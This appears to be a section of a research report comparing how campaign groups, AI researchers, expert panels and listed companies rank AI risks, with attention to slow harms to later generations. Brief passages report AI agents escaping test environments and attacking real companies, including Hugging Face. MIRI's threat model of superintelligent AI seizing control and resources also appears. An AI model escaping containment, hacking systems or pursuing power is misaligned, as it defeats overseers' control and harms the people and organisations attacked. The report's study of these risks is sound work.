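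AlgorithmWatch, whose public inventory Corrêa and colleagues used to find guidelines, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper on long-term risk, in September 2025. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI, including increasingly powerful models, poses long-term risks, that future people matter, and that people now should try to leave them a decent world. They object to treating AGI or superintelligence as the main problem. They partly blame this focus on longtermism and on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

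Their argument begins with the assumption that AGI is inevitable. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. A government that accepts this can only ask how to make AGI follow human values, not whether anyone should build it, who should, or under what limits.

Loi and colleagues then question the arithmetic. If a policy has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, multiplying the two gives ten billion lives. That is more than the number of people alive today, so by this calculation no benefit to present people alone could outweigh it. The result depends on the 1%, which they point out can't be measured the way we can measure how often a coin lands heads. It comes from experts' judgments about something that has never happened.

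Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate, leaving humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. The researchers consider this longer route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI but say that longtermists give it much less attention. They concede that empirical research is needed to show how common the bias is.

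They also think the calculation isn't morally neutral, even though making extinction the priority can look uncontroversial because almost everyone wants to avoid it. Dignity and justice are hard to include in the calculation, and anyone who relies on it has already rejected a view many people hold, that a government can't make up for violating someone's basic rights by benefiting others.

The last part of the argument is that a company can fund research on superintelligence without threatening its current business, while rules on discrimination or energy use would cost it money now. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy put into AI safety research. They also cite its fellowship programme, which placed a fellow with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who later led the U.S. Senate's work on AI policy. They conclude that speculation about future disasters takes attention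 and resources away from present-day harms (the displacement claim). The funding figure does not show that the money would otherwise have been spent on reducing present-day harms.

Some of these objections don't apply to everyone who fears superintelligence. Strong longtermists rely on the arithmetic about future people, but a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. The objection to treating AGI as inevitable fits Altman better than people who want to stop him. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development as a pessimistic form of determinism, but calling for a shutdown only makes sense if AGI can be prevented.

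AlgorithmWatch's alternative is to protect rights in ways that would also help with future problems. It develops methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and has studied election misinformation from language models in Germany and Switzerland. It also investigates the conditions of workers who train AI and the effects of data centres on nearby communities.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) also concentrates on present-day harms. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, DAIR published a reply asking people to focus on concrete risks instead. DAIR writes in its research philosophy, which Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, that its researchers "dare to imagine better futures". In those futures, technology serves marginalised communities, and people can refuse a harmful system even if it is technically feasible.

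### Campaigns against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in developing large language models. Its Statement on Superintelligence goes much further. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the statement came out on 22 October 2025 and demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 pause, which would have expired after six months regardless of progress on safety, this prohibition could last indefinitely. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met.

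More than 800 people had signed the call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI when it launched, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Center has an interest in the subject, since it published its own letter in 2023 acknowledging the risk of extinction.

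The Nation Thailand reports that signatories supporting the ban warned of mass unemployment, loss of freedom and dignity, and the erosion of human control. Someone could sign out of fear of unemployment alone, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many people think AI might kill everyone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues directly that AI could cause human extinction in its 2025 text *The Problem*, which Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed. MIRI argues that AI more intelligent than people would probably pursue goals that conflict with human well-being. The system would seek more control and resources because these would help it achieve its goals, whatever they were. It might wipe out humanity deliberately or as a side effect. MIRI therefore wants an international agreement to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, with an "off switch" that governments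 could use in time.

MIRI's Aaron Scher repeated the warning in 2026 on TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He said companies were trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". TVW also reported that employees and leaders of large AI companies had voiced concerns about the pace of development, and that models had broken out of test environments and hacked into real companies. These incidents give campaigners more concrete examples to cite than they had in 2023, though they don't prove that a superintelligence would be fatal.

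The Future of Life Institute has also broadened its argument. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns that companies are replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions". It proposes instead trustworthy AI that strengthens communities and protects human dignity. Neither danger depends on superintelligence, and AlgorithmWatch could agree with much of the declaration.

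Critics of these campaigns include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. He warned TVW's audience of a different danger, that a few organisations would capture AI and control the information everyone receives.

 

TVW reports that other sceptics think doomsday talk could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. President Trump has emphasised winning the AI race against China. He has signed orders to limit state regulation and preferred a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies examine advanced models before release.

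### Slow harms to later generations

Both camps mention harms that could build up slowly, but neither focuses on later generations. Among the groups concerned with present-day harm, AlgorithmWatch comes closest to doing so. Loi and colleagues call environmental degradation from AI's energy use a long-term problem, and criticise the longtermists William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for leaving it out of a 2025 paper on preparing for rapid AI progress. They also want today's decisions to "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

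The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on advanced AI, has joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter asking for "long-view leadership" on existential threats. The Pro-Human AI Declaration warns about people losing their roles, a concern that could also cover a gradual loss of skill and control. But the Statement on Superintelligence would do little about that loss if ordinary systems caused it, because a company could replace most of its trainees with software that is far from superintelligent.

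None of these texts describes what someone born in 2050 would inherit from the AI in use now. A campaign group could respond that it doesn't need to, because limiting surveillance and preventing extinction protect both people today and their grandchildren. That argument is weaker for harms that cause little trouble at first, such as a gradual loss of skill.

### Why the groups choose different risks

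The best-documented reason is distrust of AI companies. Both camps express it, but they distrust different claims. Loi and colleagues doubt that AGI is as certain as Altman suggests, and think companies use safety research to look responsible while avoiding accountability for present-day harms. MIRI takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously but doubts that companies can control it. It says the laboratories are not approaching the problem in "an effective and serious way".

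Both also give reasons based on evidence. AlgorithmWatch prefers harms that it can investigate and distrusts probabilities based on expert opinion. Scher cited a survey of AI researchers to support his warning, and MIRI argues that waiting for direct evidence of a fatal superintelligence would mean waiting until it was too late. The two sides disagree partly about how much proof a government needs before it acts, and further data on present systems might not settle that.

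How far an organisation's mandate explains its concern is only partly documented. AlgorithmWatch says it concentrates on the present and near future, and MIRI describes superintelligence as its concern. Tallberg and colleagues attribute the gap between businesses and other groups to their motives, since businesses seek profit and NGOs usually pursue values or principles. Their results fit this explanation, but they assumed the motives from earlier theory and did not measure them. A mandate may also result from concern, because people who fear extinction can found or join an organisation that works on it.

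The people a group represents may influence which concerns it puts first, though this is mostly an inference. PICUM works for undocumented migrants, who can report what happened to them at a border last month, and a union has members who may lose their jobs this year, so it would make sense for both to put those complaints first. People not yet born can't join or complain, so a group that answers to its members has little reason to speak for them unless its members ask it to.

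## What surveys of AI researchers and experts find

Most AI researchers never write an opinion article or sign an open letter, so the public debate mainly reflects the few who do. Surveys reach many more researchers. When a British team asked thousands of them to name their biggest worry about AI, about 3% named an existential threat. When the American project AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, at least half gave a probability of 10% or more. These results are compatible, because a person can think a danger quite possible without it being their biggest worry.

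### The one thing that worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the British survey, which comes from University College London (UCL). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online research archive since January 2020, then emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, but the paper came out only in March 2026. Of the people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The paper gives the 7.6% as its response rate. The final dataset contained 4,260 responses.

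About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The survey was available only in English, which probably reduced the Chinese share.

The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents typed their answers in an empty text box. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table below shows the four most common worries and ten others related to long-term or generational risk.

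| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (someone intends harm) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |
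| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Loss of creativity | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3.4% figure to argue that extinction gets too much attention in the media and in policy. They say that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come from how people use it.

The ranking depends on how the team divided answers into categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent AI and disempowerment are separate categories, though they all concern advanced AI that people can't control or that leaves them without control of their own lives. Together they account for up to 10.4% of answers (less if some answers had more than one of these labels), about the same as malicious use. When concerns about how people use AI are also grouped, they remain much more common, with nearly 25% of answers mentioning malicious use, misuse,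 overuse or uncritical use.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the categories involved subjective judgment, and that a larger group than the 3% worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She also found that few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific example, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could be in the same category as someone who fears fake invoices. O'Donovan and colleagues call the leading worries near- and medium-term, but the question didn't ask when respondents expected the harm.

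Few answers mention slow harms from existing systems. Loss of skills, loss of creativity, energy use and environmental harm add up to at most 6%. Only one of the sample answers in the paper mentions later generations: "Coming generations will lack creativity".

### The probability of extinction

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times among people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition and lists the earlier ones, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

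In 2016 and 2022 the survey asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 edition also asked more directly how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the 2023 survey's 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

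AI Impacts ran the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for human extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people contacted took part.

The doubling of the median may not reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so a few more people choosing 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 already gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. The mean rose by less than two percentage points between the editions.

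Campaigners sometimes mention only the extinction half of the question. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW that the median view in the survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered disempowerment, so a researcher who saw a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of humans permanently losing control without going extinct would also have answered 10%.

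O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to the survey. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Somebody who trains image classifiers does lack special data on extinction. But the UCL question is also limited, because it can't measure how seriously people take the dangers they would have named second or fifth.

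Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public.

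### How a 5% risk can fail to be the top worry

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 100 years, or about 0.05% a year if spread evenly. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that AI-generated misinformation will disrupt an election in her country within two years. She would answer 5% if asked in a survey for the probability of extinction, but she would name misinformation if asked for her main worry, since she considers it twelve times as likely and expects it much sooner.

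Suppose that 100 researchers each put the probability of extinction at 5%, but none of them names it as their main worry. A survey would find a median probability of 5% and a zero share naming extinction as their main worry, and neither figure could be worked out from the other.

Her answers look less sensible if she ranks dangers by expected deaths. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, far more than any disrupted election is likely to cause, so she should have named extinction. But she may have taken "worries" to mean what comes to mind most often, what she has already seen happen, or what her own work could make worse. She may also have written 5% because the survey called for a number, without trusting it enough to use it in a calculation, which is close to AlgorithmWatch's complaint about such estimates. The surveys don't show which explanation is right. A question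 that allows one answer also makes people choose between extinction and fraud, whether or not worrying about one makes them worry less about the other. Psychologists have tested whether it does in experiments on the public.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI that improves itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But most thought the main dangers came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. Almost half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good.

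The Cybernews survey is also one of the few conducted since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The UCL survey and the latest AI Impacts survey were published in 2026 but recorded opinions from 2024. Because the Cybernews survey had only 103 respondents and used different questions, it can't show whether the attack changed many minds.

### How wording and selection change the answer

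The clearest example of a wording effect is in forecasts of when AI will match people. Grace and colleagues asked researchers some questions about machines that could outperform humans at every possible task without help, and others about machines that could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job.

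Answers to questions about extinction also vary with the wording, though by less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several wordings from 2023, one of which limited the period to 100 years. The medians were 5%, except for one of 10%. A 2022 survey by Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in different words and got 2%. The differences are small in percentage points, but 10% is five times 2%, which would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

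Who answers a survey can affect the results even more than how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had slightly changed the question, so expertise alone can't explain the gap.

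Researchers also choose whether to reply, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Their check covers differences they could observe, such as career stage or region, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried colleagues with the same background. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

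Smartmania describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

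### What 272 risk experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. The study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They therefore knew the arguments about AI risk well, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have been more worried than the field in general.

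The study covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, panellists estimated the harm it would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

The average panellist gave a 21.5% chance that, without new safeguards, dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030. The figure was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. With practical measures, five would still have at least a 10% chance, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

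"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the AI Impacts survey. It could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. An expert could therefore expect cybercrime to cause a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause larger losses than that each year.

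Each expert on the panel also picked the three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years, much as the World Economic Forum has leaders rank risks. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts picked it, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each).

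The closeness of these three concerns suggests that experts don't worry only about present-day AI or only about advanced AI, and that the distinction matters less to them than to the campaign groups. Disinformation is a problem now, dangerous capabilities relate mostly to more advanced systems, and weapons could belong with either.

Overreliance on AI, which includes some of the gradual loss of skill and control, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists may have given weight to something the severity scale missed, or that the risk was more noticeable to people outside the relevant specialism. The first explanation seems plausible for a harm with few deaths or sudden losses to count. The researchers also warn that the scale's thresholds are easier to picture for a security disaster than for gradual social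 change.

They chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to use visible trends and long enough for AI to advance suddenly. That is reasonable for deciding what to do first, but it excludes most generational harm. If hospitals stopped teaching some diagnostic skills in 2027 and ran out of people who had them in 2055, an expert who foresaw this and considered it a disaster should still have rated the harm by 2030 as minor.

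The window still allows for harms that begin early and then last. The severity scale gives "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of catastrophe, so an expert could count a regime that took power in 2029 and stayed for a century. But the scale puts lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues concede that a figure closer to 100 million might be a better match. The long duration that would make lock-in a generational harm therefore adds little to its score.

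### Probabilities with a date

The main extinction question from AI Impacts sets no deadline, so a respondent who expects the danger in 2030 and one who expects it in 2150 can both answer 5%. The first is thinking about people now alive, and the second about their descendants.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for predictions with dates, and later checks them. In spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg itself concluded that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that the chance that it would remained worryingly high.

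Saeri and colleagues report that the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. They also report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The figures in their own study are far higher, partly because a million deaths or a large financial loss was enough to qualify.

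Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The 2026 survey gives some reason to doubt that this is because superforecasters expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gave 2028 as the year when AI would have an even chance of achieving 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave 2030.

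Researchers disagree just as much about the risk over a period closer to one generation. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number. Mathematics also stood out in the Swedish opinion articles, but only because of one author.

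| Survey or forecast | What would have to happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 edition | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 edition | The same | No deadline reported | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Existential risk tournament | Extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| *Svenska Dagbladet* | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |
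| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable damage | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

The highest average in the table is for the shortest period because that estimate also uses the lowest threshold for harm. A headline reporting a "20% chance of catastrophe" could fit several of these surveys or none, depending on what it counted as a catastrophe and over what period.

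Some warnings of extinction also concern the near term. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 a head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans "within the next decade".

### European policy experts

The surveys from UCL and AI Impacts provide little information about policymakers and civil society. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi that included both groups. This version of the Delphi method aims to bring out disagreements more than to settle them. The researchers questioned 29 European experts over two rounds in spring 2024. The first round had 22 participants: eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five from the European Commission or Parliament, and two from industry.

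The opening question covered the next 20 years, compared with five in the other Delphi study. The experts rated the risks of AI at an average of 3.95 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme), and 18% chose "extreme". Several added that they were more concerned about near- to mid-term harms to society than about long-term existential risk.

They then picked up to three main risks to democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation, nine chose bias and discrimination, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. Because the question was about democracy, these answers are weak evidence that the panel is more concerned about present-day harms in general. When the same panel ranked seven emerging issues in AI governance, "misalignment and safety risks" came fourth with an average rank of 3.76, compared with 3.38 for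 the top issue, AI's physical infrastructure. With so few people, that gap means very little.

In the second round, the panel leaned against making advanced AI the primary focus of international cooperation, with an average agreement of 2.68 out of 5. This is consistent with the comments about existential risk, though a panelist could fear advanced AI and still want international bodies to give equal attention to other problems.

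Infrastructure ranked first partly because the category combined chips and data centres with energy and water. When Ojanen and colleagues asked for the three most important gaps in European AI regulation, only two of the 22 panellists chose its neglect of AI's environmental footprint. The panel may have been thinking more about who owns the data centres than about their environmental impact.

### Do researchers know the arguments?

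Corrêa and colleagues suggested that the AI community might neglect long-term problems because it doesn't know about them. If so, explaining the arguments to researchers would change their priorities, but it would have little effect on those who have already heard the arguments and rejected them.

The UCL survey suggests that complete ignorance of the subject is uncommon. When asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% had no view either way. Some also mentioned the subject in their written answers in order to dismiss it. One was worried about people using much "more 'stupid'" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a "gone-rogue AI" like the fictional HAL 9000 or Skynet.

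Disagreement about AGI explains part of the result. Among respondents who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. But about 95% of the respondents who considered AGI inevitable still named something other than existential risk or alignment. They may expect AGI to be safe or far away, or they may be more troubled by something that has already happened.

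Some doubts rest on technical judgment. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Their view was about how AI works and what AGI would need, so a better explanation of AGI's dangers wouldn't necessarily change it.

Respondents can know about Skynet without knowing MIRI's argument about why advanced AI would seek power, and none of these surveys checked whether they could explain that argument. A test of familiarity would help, but it couldn't show on its own whether unfamiliarity explains a lack of concern. If the people who knew least were also the least concerned, they might be unconcerned because they hadn't read about the subject, or they might not have read about it because they had already decided it wasn't serious.

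A better test would measure what researchers know, explain the arguments to a randomly chosen group of them, and then compare that group's views with those of the rest. The Harvard survey comes closer to this than a single questionnaire does, because it measured people's views before and after a discussion. But its audience began with a mean risk estimate of about 50%, so it provides little evidence about researchers who put the risk near zero. And without a comparison group, any change in views might reflect the speakers' persuasiveness or the audience's mood.

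### Harms over several decades

AI Impacts came closest to asking about slow harms in 2023, when it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. TIME's article *Katja Grace* describes two of them, one in which "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population" and one in which AI worsens economic inequality. For each scenario, at least a third of participants thought substantial or extreme concern was justified. More than half thought so about misinformation.

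The gap between the UCL survey and the other survey is as large for inequality as it was for extinction. Only 3.8% of UCL respondents named inequality as their main worry, but at least a third of respondents to the other survey thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The small number of UCL respondents who named the loss of skills or environmental damage is therefore weak evidence that researchers don't care about them. Many more might have expressed concern if they had been asked about each one directly.

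The question covered the full thirty years, so it included near-term harms as well as those beyond the 25 years that define a generational risk. A researcher who feared a rigged election in 2024 and one who feared a surveillance state in 2050 could have given the same answer. The Policy Delphi's question about the next two decades has the same limitation, and it covered AI's risks as a whole. To identify concern about generational risk, a survey would need a separate question about harms that start small, grow over decades and fall mainly on people born later, and none of these surveys had one.

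## What companies disclose, test for and rank as risks

Companies listed on a stock exchange must report their main risks every year, whereas researchers' surveys are voluntary, and American executives can face lawsuits if they leave out something important. Several research teams have searched these company reports for mentions of AI, which mostly reflect the worries of companies that use it. The few companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, also publish documents about the dangers they test for, and those documents describe quite different risks.

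### AI in annual reports

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to sort the passages into ten categories, and a passage could belong to more than one.

| Category of AI risk | Share of reports, 2020 | Share of reports, 2025 |
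|---|---|---|
| Strategic or competitive | 1.7% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| Operational or technical | 1.6% | 24.2% |
| Regulation and compliance | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Reputation and ethics | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Suppliers | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Environmental impact | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.0% | 2.7% |

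None of the ten categories refers to when a harm would occur. The two most likely to include harm to later generations, workforce and environment, are near the bottom, and even they give little information about how far ahead companies are looking. The workforce category would probably include both a company that expected to run out of experienced engineers in 2050 because it had automated junior work and one that expected a strike over redundancies next spring.

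The category figures are also rough. When Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that a person had labelled, the average overlap in risk categories was 0.33, where 1 would mean identical labels. They think much of the gap arose because the model added labels that the person had missed. Labelling errors could easily reverse the order of cybersecurity and operational risk, but they are less likely to explain why competitive risk appeared about nine times as often as environmental impact.

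American filings show a similar rise. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K forms, the annual reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. About 4% of companies mentioned AI risk in 2020 and 43% in 2024. The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, but companies also mentioned societal risks such as fraud, cyberattacks and the technical limits of AI systems.

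Disclosure is even more common among the largest firms. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by mid-August 2025. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives a later count of 83% for 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that 38% of the companies named risks to their reputation and one in five named risks to cybersecurity. In Europe, The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a surge in disclosure since 2023 among S&P Europe 350 companies, which often connect AI with privacy.

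Legal risk is the closest these counts come to a long-term concern. BetaNews' *Most big US companies now flag AI use* describes it as "longer-tail" than the other risks, meaning that a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty may take years to arrive, though most of the people harmed would already be alive today.

### Naming a risk and acting on it

Jaworski and Sutton counted a disclosure as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A company would qualify by reporting that it had set aside £5 million to make three systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a certain date, but not by writing that "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business." Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met this standard, or about 67 of 1,561, which is roughly a tenth of those that mentioned AI risk at all.

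Board expertise in AI also seems to lag behind risk disclosure. PR Newswire reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, far below the share of companies disclosing AI risk. The gap suggests that companies often disclose AI risk as a legal precaution, though it doesn't prove that boards are inactive, since they can hire advisers.

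Annual reports are also a poor place to look for concern about later generations, because the 10-K form covers only the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Suppose an accountancy firm replaces its trainees with software. For twenty years it can hire experienced accountants from rivals that still train them, and by the time none are left, the directors who made the decision have retired. The profession and its future clients bear most of the harm, so the firm may have nothing to report. Discounting and weak legal liability could also keep long-term harms out of annual reports. The absence of generational harm from these reports therefore shows that companies don't consider it a material threat to their own business, but not whether their directors worry about it in other ways.

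Companies also had reasons to leave climate change, another slow harm, out of their disclosures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite studies showing that firms often under-reported climate risks until regulators forced them to disclose more. A rule requiring companies to report AI's effects over 25 years might have the same result. It might also produce a lot of boilerplate, since researchers still disagree about whether similar guidance on cybersecurity improved the quality of disclosures or only their length.

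### The same people, two horizons

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* compares short-term and long-term risks more directly. In August and September 2025, the Forum asked about 1,300 people from business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society to rate the severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7 over the next two years and over the next ten.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years, with an average severity of 3.50. Over ten years it ranked fifth, with 5.28, behind extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation. No other risk rose as far between the two rankings.

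The comparison is informative because only the time horizon changed, while the respondents, the list of risks and the scale stayed the same. The UCL and AI Impacts surveys also produced different results about what researchers think, but that difference could have come from who answered or how the question was worded.

The result is also relevant to the four reasons Corrêa and colleagues suggested for the neglect of long-term problems. A group that thought the dangers of AI were unreal, or had never heard of them, would be unlikely to have ranked them fifth out of 33. The Forum's respondents seem to believe in the danger but expect most of it later.

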